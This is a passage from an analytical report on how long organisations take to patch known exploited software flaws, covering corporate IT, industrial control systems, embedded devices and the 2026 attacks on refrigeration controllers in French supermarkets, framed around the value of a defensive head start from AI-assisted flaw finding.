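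The same arithmetic probably explains why size matters so much in Moody's data. In an average month of 2025, 78% of the organisations with the most internet-facing systems had a KEV flaw that had been visible for at least 45 days, compared with 7% of those with the fewest. Large organisations were no slower at closing flaws, but they had more machines on which to miss one.

Averages can also depend on how analysts group the machines. The security firm Tenable, which also contributed to Verizon's report, sorted KEV flaws by type of product. Its *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that in nearly all categories, more than half of the affected machines still had the flaw, with programming tools the worst. This breakdown weights programming tools the same as Windows, whereas Qualys' total depends mostly on software that runs on millions of machines.

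How unfixed cases are counted can change a median more than anything else. Suppose a company finds a flaw on ten servers and patches four of them, on days 6, 10, 16 and 40. The median over the patched servers is 13 days, although most of the servers are still vulnerable. If the company then patches three more, on days 200, 250 and 300, the median over the patched servers rises to 40 days, so patching more servers makes the company look slower. When all ten servers are counted, the company took 200 days to patch half of them.

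Verizon's 43-day median almost certainly has this weakness. If it covered every case, organisations would have completely fixed half of their KEV flaws by day 43, but they only ever fixed 26%. If it covers just that 26%, they had completely fixed about 13% by day 43.

Leaving out open cases lowers the median less in Qualys' data, because owners closed most of the cases. The median time from listing to closure is 13 days for closed cases. With open cases included, it rises to somewhere between 13 and 19 days.

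For a defensive head start, the 87-day median is the better guide to machines that attackers can reach directly from the internet. But a median gives little information about the machines that stay vulnerable longest, and those may matter more. Moody's compared industries and found that those with more old KEV flaws in February 2024 had more cyber incidents over the next two years, but it found no clear link between an industry's average patching speed and its incidents. Industries differ in many other ways, so this is only a correlation, but it makes sense because an attacker needs just one vulnerable machine.

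### What takes the time

In the invented example of the file-transfer program, one company took 20 days from its scanner's first report to install the patch. Suppose it spent four days finding out which department ran the server and a week testing the patch on a copy. It then waited three days for the weekly meeting that approves changes, and six more for a night when the server could be taken out of service for the installation, which took less than an hour.

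Neither Qualys nor Moody's measures how long each of these steps takes in real companies, but the differences between kinds of machine give some indication. Qualys examined 52 KEV flaws for which it knew the date of the first attack. On laptops and other staff computers, the median time to close a flaw was consistently under 14 days, even for flaws with more than 12 million cases. The median was 232 days for a flaw in IOS XE, the software on many Cisco routers and switches, 231 days for one in F5's network equipment and 125 days for one in Oracle's WebLogic application server.

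Attackers were using all of these flaws, so a lack of urgency can hardly explain a gap of months. Companies have tools that send a patch to thousands of laptops overnight, and each restart inconveniences only one person. Restarting a main router can cut off a whole building. Administrators often update such equipment by hand, after a test, in a time slot the company has approved in advance. Factories and power stations have even fewer of these slots.

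Companies also have to find the affected systems. Spring4Shell was a flaw in Spring, a set of ready-made components that programmers build into Java programs. A company may not know which of its programs contain Spring, and may have to wait for each supplier to release its own update. The median time to close Spring4Shell was 49 days, but the mean was 266, because some machines took far longer than the rest. Qualys blames such gaps on forgotten servers, laptops away from the office and software that staff installed without telling the IT department.

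Stevens, in *Why Patching Cadence Should Be a Risk Priority in 2026*, also names unclear ownership and old systems, and notes that a company sometimes cannot patch quickly and has to rely on mitigations instead. Moody's found that 85% of Japanese companies outside finance had a KEV flaw that had been visible for at least 45 days, compared with 41% of Japanese financial institutions. Moody's thinks the likely reasons are old systems at the non-financial companies and more formal security rules at the financial institutions.

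Staff are scarce too. Help Net Security's *Lessons for organizations from the Verizon 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) describes businesses with small IT and security teams that also have to meet several new EU regulations. More staff could test more patches at once and find more forgotten servers, but they would still have to wait for a night when a router can be switched off before patching it.

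A long warning does not help much if a company's patching routine stays the same. Attackers first used the WebLogic flaw 71 days after disclosure, but the average organisation took 242 days to patch it. A flaw in UnRAR, a program that unpacks compressed files, went 70 days without a known attack, and organisations took an average of 178 days to patch it. Of the 52 flaws in Qualys' data, attackers had exploited 29 by the day of disclosure, so no owner could have patched those first. The average organisation patched before the first attack in only about six of the other 23 cases.

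These 52 flaws are not a random sample, since Qualys chose those with the best-documented attacks, and such flaws tend to be famous. Comparing an average closing time with the date of the first attack also overstates how badly defenders do, because the first attack usually hits only a few victims. Even so, the WebLogic and UnRAR cases cast doubt on how much a short exclusive window would help. In both, owners had more than two months without known attacks, and on average they were still far from finished patching.

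### Software that updates itself

Software that updates itself avoids most of these steps. The vendor's update program is already on every machine, so nobody has to search for affected copies, and it installs the patch without waiting for a meeting. The main delay left is the restart, as with Chrome, and customers of an online service don't have to restart anything.

Qualys' median of under 14 days for staff computers is a rough upper limit on patch time for software that installs its own updates. The median also covers programs that administrators update centrally, often after testing, which probably takes longer. However, it excludes vulnerabilities that owners never fixed.

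WinRAR, another program for compressed files, runs on ordinary desktop computers, but users have to download each new version themselves. Attackers began exploiting a flaw in it 110 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the average organisation took 137 days to close the flaw, and about 15% of the vulnerable machines still had it a year later. This is only one program, but it suggests that fast patching on desktops depends at least partly on automatic updates.

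Online services have a different weak point in their customers' settings, which a vendor can't repair as it can its own code. Verizon looked at suppliers whose cloud accounts lacked a properly working second login step, such as a code sent to a phone. Only 23% of the suppliers fixed all of these accounts, although the suppliers as a group closed half of the problems within a month. For weak passwords and excessive permissions, closing half took almost eight months.

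A head start would therefore help more with some software than with others. If defenders find a browser flaw early in a six-month head start, most users could have the fix long before attackers get a comparable model. If they find a flaw in router software and owners take as long to patch as they did with the Cisco flaw, more than half of the routers will still be vulnerable when the six months end.

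### Whether companies got worse at patching

Verizon's figures for 2025 are worse than those for 2024 on every measure, but organisations also had more to patch. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon blames the decline on the growing number of flaws. A rough calculation supports this. The median organisation had 11 KEV flaws in 2024, when 38% were completely fixed, and 16 in 2025, when 26% were. Organisations therefore seem to have completely fixed about four KEV flaws each year.

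The calculation combines a median with an overall percentage, so it may not describe any real organisation. It fits the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, which describes growing demand for repairs and flat capacity to make them, and compares this to an economy where prices rise but output does not.

However, capacity grew in Qualys' data. Owners closed 480 million cases in the latest year, up 68% from 285 million the year before, while total cases rose 78%. Some of the growth may come from Qualys' scanners covering more machines, but a workforce that had hit what Qualys calls a "hard ceiling" could not have closed two-thirds more cases in a year. Qualys sells automated patching and uses the ceiling as its main argument for buying it.

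The two results are compatible if companies mostly added automated patches on ordinary computers. That would close many more cases without completely fixing many more flaws, because a flaw counts as completely fixed only when every affected machine has the patch, including servers that are hard to update.

Part of the decline in Qualys' curve comes from starting the count on the day of listing. The share of cases still open a week after listing rose by 8.1 percentage points between the last two years, but about 5.4 of those points were already there on the day of listing, because owners had closed a smaller share of cases by then. Qualys attributes this to volume, since owners patched 30% more cases before listing but had 78% more to deal with.

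Companies may also have less time to patch before CISA lists a flaw, since Rapid7's figures suggest that CISA now lists severe flaws much sooner after disclosure than it used to. If so, measuring from the listing date makes patching look slower even when owners patch exactly as before. Measured from detection, the share of flaws still open after a week rose only from 58.3% to 60.2%.

The closed cases also don't show whether companies sped up. Their median time from detection to closure stayed at 9 days, while the mean fell from 32 days to about 24. Qualys takes the lower mean as proof that companies sped up, but that mean leaves out recent cases that are still open and will rise as owners close them.

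The share of cases still open a week after detection has stayed between 58% and 64% for four years, while the number of cases grew almost eightfold. Verizon suggests this may be the "speed of light" for patching, a limit no organisation can beat by trying harder. In IT Brew's *By the numbers*, Verizon's lead author Alex Pinto says patching faster is "impossible" at current volumes and recommends limiting what attackers can reach.

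A stable average is weak evidence for such a limit. Moody's found that banks have fewer old flaws than most industries and fix them faster, and that software companies are among the quickest to fix them. Some of Qualys' customers regularly patch before CISA lists a flaw. The steady first week looks more like the result of monthly patch cycles and approval meetings, which a company can change if it accepts a higher risk that a patch will break something.

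The evidence that companies became slower at patching a given machine is weak. There is better evidence that they leave more flaws incompletely fixed, apparently because they have more flaws to fix. All of these data also come from before the number of new disclosures doubled between January and August 2026, and Moody's warns that patching times may have changed since its data were collected. If organisations continue to fix about four KEV flaws a year completely and the median number they face rises from 16 to 24, the share they fix will fall from 26% to about 17%.

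## Industrial control systems

Patching takes even longer in the systems that run power stations, waterworks and factories, which the industry calls operational technology, or OT. Small, rugged computers called controllers read sensors and open valves or start motors according to a stored program. Staff watch the process and change its settings on operator stations, while engineers write the controllers' programs on engineering workstations, which usually run Windows. A plant network connects these machines and normally links to the company's office network.

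### Why patches wait for a shutdown

Many plants stop production only once or twice a year, and a controller normally has to restart to load a patch, as *ICSPatch* (Rajput, Doumanidis and Maniatakos, 2023) explains. While it restarts, it does not control the pump or furnace attached to it, and few plants can safely run by hand during the restart. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 696 industrial security practitioners by the SANS Institute, which sells security training. Only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know.

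The control system's supplier tests the patch with its own software before the shutdown, and may refuse to support a plant that installs a patch it hasn't tested. Some controllers belong to safety systems, which stop the process when the pressure or temperature gets too high. These systems are certified for a particular combination of hardware and software, so a change can require a new safety assessment. Parsons, in *Risk-Based Vulnerability Management and Patching Industrial Systems*, advises security staff to analyse patches with the plant's engineers instead of following the schedule for office computers.

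Controllers often stay in service for 15 to 30 years, and the supplier may stop writing patches long before that. Plant computers running Windows 10 have the same problem, since Microsoft ended support for it in October 2025. The *Annual OT/ICS Cybersecurity Report* (2026) from TXOne Networks, which sells industrial security products, draws on a survey of 200 senior security executives. Its chapter *From Visibility to Action* reports that 51% named outdated systems as a barrier to patching and 46% named a poor overview of their own equipment.

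Rajput and colleagues developed a way to repair code in a controller's memory while the controller keeps running. This would avoid a restart, but the repair would still need testing and approval.

### One plant and a six-month window

Suppose selected defenders get a flaw-finding model on 1 January and attackers get a comparable one on 1 July. A controller manufacturer uses the model to find a flaw and releases a patch on 15 February. One of its customers is a chemical plant that shuts down once a year. The supplier of the plant's control system needs 30 days to approve the patch, and the plant's engineers need another 30 to test it on a spare controller and plan the work, so they are ready to install it on 16 April.

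| Shutdown begins | Patch installed | Days after release | Compared with 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | 8 March of the next year | 386 | 250 days late |
| 10 May | 10 May | 84 | 52 days early |
| 7 September | 7 September | 204 | 68 days late |

Only a shutdown between 16 April and 30 June comes in time. If shutdowns were spread evenly over the year, 21% of plants with one shutdown a year would have it in that period, as would 42% of plants with two shutdowns six months apart. Without the 60 days of approval and planning, the 21% would rise to 37%. Real shutdowns are not spread evenly. Many power stations shut down in spring or autumn, when demand is low, so these shares depend on the month in which the window opens.

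The plant can reduce the risk before its shutdown by blocking outside connections to the controller on the day the advisory appears and by patching duplicate operator stations one at a time while production continues.

### How many controllers go unpatched

Academic measurements mostly cover controllers that respond over the internet. In *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, Rodda and Mavroudis (2025) used a search engine for connected devices to find 68,243 pieces of industrial equipment. About 1,200 controllers of one Rockwell model still had a flaw that lets an attacker run programs on them, more than seven years after it was disclosed in January 2018 and a fix became available. Rodda and Mavroudis also found that about half of the Siemens controllers they checked lacked fixes for known flaws. Rockwell was still offering a version with a flaw it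 had fixed in July 2021, apparently without a warning.

Older studies followed devices over time. *When will my PLC support Mirai?* (Dodson, Beresford and Thomas, 2020) tracked more than 10,000 devices for four years and found that fewer than 25% ever received a software update. *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied more than 100,000 devices and found that fewer than 30% moved to a patched version within 60 days of a disclosure.

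The share updated in four years is no larger than the share patched in 60 days, which seems odd, but both figures are upper limits and the samples differ. Dodson and colleagues could only follow devices they could recognise year after year, so their sample probably over-represents equipment that nobody changes.

This result gives a rough estimate of the share of devices that would be updated in a six-month window. If a quarter of the devices each got one update, at random times over the four years, about 3% would get it in any given six months. If the owners of those devices installed every update promptly, the share would be close to 25%.

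All these samples have a bias that is hard to correct. Owners who leave a controller open to the internet are probably less careful than others, which would make patching look worse than it is. But owners of controllers on closed networks may patch even less, because they rely on the separation for protection. Some of the supposed controllers are honeypots, which can imitate old software, and Rodda and Mavroudis warn that the search engine recognises only some of these.

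*Online Discoverability and Vulnerabilities of ICS/SCADA Devices in the Netherlands* (2020) found far fewer problems, identifying known flaws in 63 of 989 exposed devices, or 6%. But scans can miss flaws when devices give little information about themselves. Of the devices that Rodda and Mavroudis found using Modbus, a common industrial protocol, only about a fifth gave any details of their make, and almost none gave their software version.

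The total number of exposed devices is even less certain. Bitsight's *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (2026) reports around 170,000 exposed internet addresses a month for most of 2025. A study by Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory counted 19.6 million devices and services in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet*. The studies cover different protocols, and one device can run several services.

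The security firm Claroty analysed almost a million industrial devices in its customers' networks and found flaws from the KEV catalogue in 12% of them, according to BetaNews' *Operational tech devices exposed to known vulnerabilities* (2025). In 40% of the organisations, some of these devices had an insecure internet connection. The unpatched share is higher than 12%, because that figure leaves out devices whose only known flaws are not in the catalogue.

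In the TXOne Networks survey, 90% of executives said their companies patch frequently, but only 24% said updates reach more than 90% of their equipment. Another 57% put their coverage above 70%. These figures are much higher than the academic scans suggest. Executives may overestimate how much their staff patch, and their figures probably include many Windows computers, which are easier to update than controllers.

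### Which flaws need a patch

CISA published 508 advisories on industrial control systems in 2025, 20% more than the year before, according to EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026). The industrial security firm Dragos reports in *Launched* (2026), which introduces its latest annual review, that 25% of the advisories it reviewed for 2025 offered neither a patch nor a mitigation. The share without a patch must be at least as high, because some advisories offer only a mitigation.

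Advisories can also arrive late. In several cases, Dragos told a vendor about a flaw that attackers were already using, then waited more than 90 days for the vendor to make it public. Time-to-patch measured from disclosure leaves out those months.

Dragos sorts flaws by urgency. It rated 3% "Now", meaning that owners should act immediately, and 71% "Next", meaning that they can use a mitigation or wait for the next maintenance period. It rated 27% "Never" because those flaws rarely require action. A Dragos press release (2026) gives slightly different figures, with 2% rated "Now" and 26% of advisories lacking both a patch and a mitigation.

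If these ratings are right, a plant that waits for its yearly shutdown takes little risk with most flaws. But Dragos sells network monitoring, one of the measures it recommends instead of immediate patching, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The ratings also reflect what attackers can do today.

Records of actual attacks support the same conclusion. EmberOT, which also sells industrial security products, found confirmed attacks on only 29 of 2,203 flaws rated high or critical in 2024 and 2025, or 1.3%. Dragos reports a 4% rate of active exploitation for 2025. Both figures probably miss some attacks, since Dragos found adequate monitoring of the industrial network in only 46% of its assessments. They also exclude attacks that send a controller ordinary commands, because those attacks don't need to exploit a flaw.

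### Controllers that obey any command

Many industrial security specialists consider patching a poor measure of a plant's safety because so many controllers accept commands from any machine that can reach them. The Modbus protocol has no login and no encryption. A Modbus message can write a new value to a controller's memory, and if that value is a pump's speed setting, the pump changes speed no matter who sent the message. Fixing a programming error elsewhere in the controller does not prevent this.

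*Two Decades of SCADA Exploitation* (2019) traces the weakness of industrial control protocols to their developers' assumption that these networks would be physically separate from the internet. Dragos' *A Year in Vulnerabilities*, a review of flaws from 2017, reports that many patches did not fully remove the risk because the components were insecure by design.

*Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (2023) found that many controllers have insecure ways of updating their firmware, the software built into the device. If a controller does not check for the manufacturer's digital signature, an attacker who controls an engineering workstation can use the update function to install modified firmware.

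Newer controllers are more secure, but owners adopt them slowly. Siemens added encryption and a login to its protocol in 2014. The older S7-300 cannot use either, and Rodda and Mavroudis still found it to be one of the two most common Siemens controllers on the internet. If controllers last 20 years on average, owners replace about 2.5% of them in six months, so a safer design finished during an exclusive window would reach very few plants before the window closes.

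The usual advice is to separate the plant network from other networks. A firewall blocks most traffic from the offices, and anyone connecting from outside must first log in to a monitored computer, often called a jump host. An outsider who cannot reach a controller cannot exploit its flaws or its lack of a login. The plant can also often add a firewall rule without stopping production. In its slides, Dragos (2026) reported that 73% of the flaws it assessed were deep inside the industrial network, where separation should keep attackers from reaching them, and 22% were in equipment at the border with the company network.

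In practice, separation is often missing. Dragos found it to be poor in 81% of its assessments. The security firm Forescout studied 47,700 network segments (sections of a company's network) at 209 organisations (Mimura, 2026, Security Measures Lab). Only 13% of the segments with industrial equipment contained nothing else, according to *Network Segmentation Failures Expand the Corporate Attack Surface* (Muncaster, 2026). Claroty's *New Research Uncovers Tens of Thousands of Consumer Devices* (November 2026) describes game consoles and connected cars on industrial and other critical networks.

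All three firms sell products that address this problem, and Forescout's 13% may understate how well plants separate their networks. Operator stations and engineering workstations belong on the same network as the controllers, but most run Windows, and Dragos notes that people often misclassify them as ordinary IT. Still, a plant with weak separation cannot cite separation as a reason to leave controllers unpatched.

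### How attackers reached industrial sites

Some attacks fit the industry's argument well. Rodda and Mavroudis describe how malware called FrostyGoop turned off the heating in Ukrainian apartment buildings in 2024 by sending Modbus commands to controllers. The controllers accepted the commands because Modbus does not check who sent them. Fixing bugs in the controllers would not have stopped those commands, but blocking access to the controllers would have.

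Between November 2023 and January 2024, a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers broke into controllers made by Unitronics. According to the Dragos slides, CISA counted at least 75 compromised controllers, including at least 34 at US water and wastewater sites. The slides describe the group's victims as easy-to-access targets. An owner could have taken such a controller off the internet without waiting for a shutdown.

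Other attackers had to get through several machines before reaching industrial equipment. Dodson and colleagues note that Stuxnet, BlackEnergy 3 and CrashOverride all reached it through Windows computers, and that the equipment was not directly connected to the internet. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, used several Windows zero-days, and USB sticks carried it into networks with no internet connection. Defenders might have stopped it by finding and fixing those Windows flaws first.

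Recent break-ins give more reason to patch quickly, but mainly for devices at the edge of the network. A group that Dragos calls SYLVANITE exploited flaws in Ivanti's remote-access software within 48 hours of disclosure. Dragos found the group in US electric and water utilities and saw it hand over its access to VOLTZITE, a group that overlaps with the Chinese state-backed hackers known as Volt Typhoon. VOLTZITE also got into US pipeline operations through cellular gateways, which connect remote equipment over the mobile network, and moved from there to engineering workstations.

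Ransomware groups use similar routes. Dragos's *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q3 2026* (Mooney, 2026) reports that attacks on industrial companies rose 11% that quarter and links them to flaws in edge devices, which sit between a company's network and the internet. Such an attack can stop a plant without compromising a controller. If criminals encrypt the Windows servers that run the operator stations, staff can no longer see or control the process, even though the pumps and valves still work.

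Patches do not stop attackers who log in with a stolen password. Dragos says that 73% of all the cases it has investigated involved stolen logins for remote-access software or jump hosts. Its slides give the same figure for cases that involved either stolen logins or the exploitation of flaws in these systems, so the share that a patch could have prevented is unclear. *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms* reports that half of the incidents in an earlier SANS survey began with unauthorised access from outside, often through connections that other companies use for maintenance.

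These cases support the industry's argument for controllers but not for the equipment that protects them. Owners can patch a gateway or remote-access server without waiting for the plant's yearly shutdown, although losing remote access during the restart can be inconvenient. While only defenders had a flaw-finding model, it would probably do more good on this equipment than on controllers. But owners would have to install the resulting fixes within days to stay ahead of groups like SYLVANITE.

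The difficulty of attacking controllers at scale has given them some protection. Dodson and colleagues ran 120 honeypots and searched 70 million posts on underground forums, and found that cybercriminals had little interest or skill in attacking industrial equipment. They attribute this partly to the variety of devices and the effort needed to learn to attack them. They also warn that one good tool in the hands of less skilled criminals could quickly change this. An AI model that can work with industrial protocols could be such a tool. Once attackers obtained it, most owners would have to rely on network separation, because so few controllers get updates.

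## Embedded devices and the 2026 attacks on refrigeration controllers

An embedded device is a machine run by a small built-in computer that does one job, such as a home router, a security camera, a hospital's infusion pump or the controller of a supermarket's freezers. Many owners never think about its firmware. A chemical plant has engineers who know which controllers it uses and when they can stop them. Shops, households and small clinics often have nobody in that role, so a fix can be available for years without reaching the device.

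### How a fix reaches the device

Several companies usually contribute to one device's firmware. A chip maker supplies basic software with its chip, and a module maker adapts that software to a small circuit board that other companies build into their products. The device brand then adds its own program. A fix to the chip maker's code has to pass through all three companies, and then somebody has to install it.

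| Who | Task | Common reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Fix the basic software | The chip is too old for further updates |
| Module maker | Adapt the fix to its board | It altered the original code, and the fix no longer fits |
| Device brand | Build, test and publish new firmware | It has ended support or gone out of business |
| Installer | Put the firmware on the device | The maintenance contract does not cover software |
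| Owner | Order the work and pay for it | The owner does not know that the device exists |

Some cheap devices cannot receive new firmware, and others need a technician to install it on site. Owners can overlook a device because it came with the building or sits inside a larger machine.

Every step has to succeed, so modest failure rates compound. If each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, only about a third of devices get the fix (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If each step takes 60 days, the fix reaches devices after 300 days, while attackers can study the chip maker's version as soon as it is public.

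In August 2021, the security firm IoT Inspector disclosed flaws in software from the chip maker Realtek and found affected products from at least 65 brands. Within two days, attackers were trying to exploit one of the flaws. Even where Realtek had a fix ready, each brand had to build it into its own firmware.

### The attack on French supermarkets

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers in hundreds of French supermarkets. Many of the controllers were AK-SM and AK-SC models from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss. These manage a shop's fridges and freezers, and technicians can change the temperatures remotely through a web page.

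Freezers periodically defrost, warming up briefly to melt the ice on their cooling coils. Martin (2026) reports in *EU cyber law won't force fixes for fridge controllers* that the attackers forced some units to defrost continuously at 50°C. In a shop near Bordeaux, they reportedly changed a freezer's setting from −22°C to 150°C. Poireault (2026) adds in *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* that a technician there saw several settings change every second, which suggests that the attackers used a script.

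*Danfoss-systemer ramt i cyberangreb på franske supermarkeder* (B.T., 2026) reports Danfoss's statement that a "limited number" of systems were affected, but also counts at least 300 Intermarché and Netto shops and 100 from Coopérative U. The Paris prosecutor's office later estimated about 700 victims. Martin puts the losses at tens of millions of euros, mostly spoiled food, which works out at tens of thousands per victim. One shop in Haguenau lost over €200,000, according to *Danfoss au cœur de la cyberattaque qui fait chauffer les frigos d’Intermarché* (Lazzaroni, 2026). *Frostbitten in France* (Ellzey, 2026) also reports some fires.

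Nobody has publicly confirmed how the attackers got in. Two months earlier, *Freeze the Controller, Defrost the Food* (Zaltzman, 2026), written for the security firm Claroty, had described several flaws in Danfoss' newer AK-SM 800A. One let an outsider bypass the login by abusing a hidden "code of the day", and another let any logged-in user run commands on the controller. An attacker who combined the two could turn off the cooling and falsify the temperature readings so that staff would not notice.

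The attack also hit controllers sold under the Dixell and Copeland brands, so these flaws cannot explain all of it. Some attackers may not have needed a flaw. Doriane (2026), in *Refrigeration as Critical Infrastructure*, found that many of the Danfoss web pages used unencrypted connections, which can reveal a technician's password to anyone who intercepts the traffic.

### Whether updates existed

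Press reports that the controllers no longer received updates are only partly right. The dates below come mainly from Danfoss' security advisories and its customer newsletter, *Tech Insider October 2025* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Danfoss phases out the AK-SC 255 and AK-SC 355 |
| May 2021 | Danfoss declares the AK-SM 800 to be at the end of its life |
| 2022 | Attackers hit 16 Russian and 40 Israeli shops that use the AK-SM 800 |
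| 24 March 2025 | Danfoss discloses the login flaw in the AK-SM 800A, fixed in version 4.2 |
| 1 August 2025 | Danfoss discloses two more flaws, fixed in version 4.3.1 |
| October 2025 | Danfoss announces an end to all service for its old models |
| 9 August 2026 | Claroty publishes its full analysis |
| 11 October 2026 | The French attack begins |

Owners of the AK-SM 800A could get fixes for newly found flaws, but owners of the AK-SM 800 and AK-SC 355 could not. Danfoss told reporters that most of the affected controllers were either old models or AK-SM 800As with outdated firmware, but did not say how many there were of each. Copeland said the flaw in its products was in a discontinued generation.

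If attackers used the login flaw in an AK-SM 800A, its owner had already had 566 days to install the fix. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had also publicised the flaw in *ICSA-25-140-03* (2025), 57 days after Danfoss' first advisory.

Installing the update could itself cause problems. Danfoss' *License agreement* warns that version 4 restarts the controller and immediately applies stricter security settings, so owners should first check whether outside suppliers connect to it. Owners who are unsure how their controller communicates should update it only with someone on site, which could mean hundreds of visits for a chain with hundreds of shops.

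Responsibility for these controllers is also split. Doriane explains that outside contractors often install and maintain them without involving the retailer's IT department. The retailer's security team may not know that a freezer controller exists, and the contractor who does know is hired to keep the food cold, not to secure the device.

### Patching took over a year and disconnecting took days

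The reported 71% fall in exposed controllers is accurate, though it is based on the number of visible web control panels, not the number of controllers. Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected devices, found 1,825 visible Danfoss panels in France on 11 October, 1,781 the next day and 537 on 14 October (Poireault 2026, *France*).

Patching did not cause the fall in the number of panels visible online. Panels with fixed and unfixed versions disappeared from the scans at about the same rate. If many owners had installed the update and stayed online, the share with fixed versions would have grown. Some owners may have patched their controllers after disconnecting them, which a scan cannot detect.

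On the day of the attack, 74% of the visible French panels ran versions older than 4.3.1, which had been available for 436 days. Time-to-patch for the typical exposed controller was therefore more than 14 months. The old models cannot run version 4.3.1, so they could never be patched. Some of the 74% may be these models, since the panel alone does not show which controller is behind it. Once they acted, most owners took their devices offline in under three days.

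In *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026), published on 12 October, the French cybersecurity agency's CERT-FR also told owners to start by disconnecting the controllers or filtering who could reach them. It told anyone who suspected a break-in to then reset the device to its factory state, install the available patches and change the passwords. Disconnecting a controller does not undo settings an attacker has already changed.

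Owners could have disconnected the controllers at any time before the attack, and Danfoss had advised them to keep such devices off the open internet. The company noted in its October 2025 newsletter that all 40 Israeli shops lacked a proper firewall or VPN, an encrypted connection that requires a login. Yet Claroty, using Censys data, counted 2,765 exposed devices in August 2026, and Censys counted 2,991 panels worldwide on 11 October. The two searches may have differed, but there is no sign that Claroty's warning reduced the number of exposed devices.

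News of the French attack had less effect abroad. The number of panels outside France fell 17%, from 1,166 to 966. (Poireault reverses the dates, but 2,991 minus 1,825 leaves 1,166 for 11 October.) Attackers struck again on 2 November. Martin (2026), in *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*, reports more than 50 affected shops in Belgium and others in Sweden, Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Kovacs (2026), in *Over 100 European Stores Hit as Supermarket Fridge Attacks Return*, puts the total above 100 and names Danfoss and Copeland controllers as the suspected targets. The affected owners had had three weeks' warning, much longer than most French owners took to disconnect.

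The total number of exposed controllers is uncertain. Doriane found 6,212 internet addresses with Danfoss panels in under a week, about twice Censys' count. Bitsight's *Supermarket refrigeration cyberattacks* (2026) warns of inflated counts and honeypots. The percentage fall in France is more reliable than the totals because Censys compared its own scans, taken a few days apart.

Disconnecting a controller also protects it against flaws that nobody has found yet. In October the newest firmware was version 5.3.2. By mid-November Germany's cybersecurity agency was warning of flaws in all versions up to that one, according to *Germany Warns Operators to Secure Vulnerable Danfoss Refrigeration Controls* (EconoTimes, 2026). On 2 December, *Danfoss Working on Refrigeration System Fix* (gHale, 2026) described a flaw that lets attackers run programs on the same controller series, for which Danfoss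 was still preparing a fix. An owner who had installed every update but left the controller online would have been vulnerable both times.

An owner who disconnects the controllers loses remote maintenance and may lose remote alarms. Poireault notes that European rules require supermarkets to keep timestamped temperature records and have an alarm for abnormal warming, which is one reason the fridges are online. A VPN keeps these functions, but somebody has to set it up in each shop.

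The French reaction was also unusually fast. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* tracked four other types of device from June 2025 to March 2026, all of which attackers had previously targeted. The number of exposed Unitronics controllers, the type that CyberAv3ngers attacked in US waterworks, fell by only 3% in those nine months. Exposure of the other three types fell by 7% to 31%. The Unitronics count began about a year and a half after the waterworks attacks, so it excludes any early rush to disconnect.

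A defensive head start in finding flaws in old controllers is useful only if someone gets the owners to disconnect or replace the devices. Publishing a flaw would tell attackers about a weakness that no patch will remove. A private warning would be safer, but it has to reach someone who can act on it. Internet providers could help warnings reach owners, since they know which customer uses an address, and Doriane found the exposed panels mostly on ordinary telecom networks such as Orange and Proximus.

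### Routers, cameras and medical equipment

The *Home Router Security Report 2020*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, also found long delays in updating home routers. It examined the firmware of 127 routers from seven brands. Forty-six had received no security update in the previous year. More than a third used a version of Linux whose last security fixes dated from 2011 or earlier, so even a router with recent firmware could contain very old flaws. The report covers only the firmware that brands released, so it does not count the further delay before owners installed it.

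Hikvision's cameras are an example of that second delay. In September 2021 the Chinese manufacturer released a fix for a flaw that let outsiders take full control of many of its cameras. Eleven months later the security firm CYFIRMA checked a sample of 285,000 Hikvision devices on the internet and found that about 80,000 (28%) were still vulnerable. That is about three times the share of KEV cases still open after a year in Qualys' data on company machines, though CYFIRMA's sample included only devices that anyone could reach.

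Hospitals keep equipment much longer than most households do. In September 2022 the FBI warned that medical devices often stay in use for 10 to 30 years. It cited research that found known critical flaws in 53% of connected medical and other smart devices in hospitals. The figure does not measure how many of these devices an attacker could reach.

Disconnecting from the internet works less well for some of these devices than for freezer controllers. A camera can still record to a local disk, but a router is useless offline, so its owner can usually only patch it, turn off remote administration or replace it. A hospital can keep a scanner off the internet, but the scanner may still have to send images over the internal network, where an attacker could reach it from an infected office computer.

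### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected hardware and software sold in the EU, and its requirements take effect in stages. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, told Martin that the reporting requirement also applies to products no longer on sale or supported. The agency would not say whether any manufacturer had reported the French attack.

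Manufacturers must fix flaws and supply free security updates for products placed on the market from 11 December 2027. They must do so for a support period that they set and state. Under Article 13 of the Act, this period must reflect how long people can be expected to use the product, and must be at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. Manufacturers must also deal with flaws in components they bought from others, so a device brand could no longer blame its chip maker for a missing fix.

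A five-year support period would not have protected the old French controllers. If Danfoss sold the last AK-SM 800 in May 2021, support would have ended in May 2026, five months before the attack. Refrigeration controllers stay in use longer than five years, so under the new rules a manufacturer would have to justify such a short period.

The prospect of new duties may even have shortened support for old products. In its 2025 newsletter, Danfoss cited "recent European cybersecurity legislation" as a reason to stop the minor services it still offered for the AK-SM 800, because continuing them would oblige it to maintain security updates. According to ENISA, however, the Cyber Resilience Act exempts products sold before December 2027 from its update duties. But Danfoss did not name the law it meant, and the newsletter also mentions EU rules for radio equipment.

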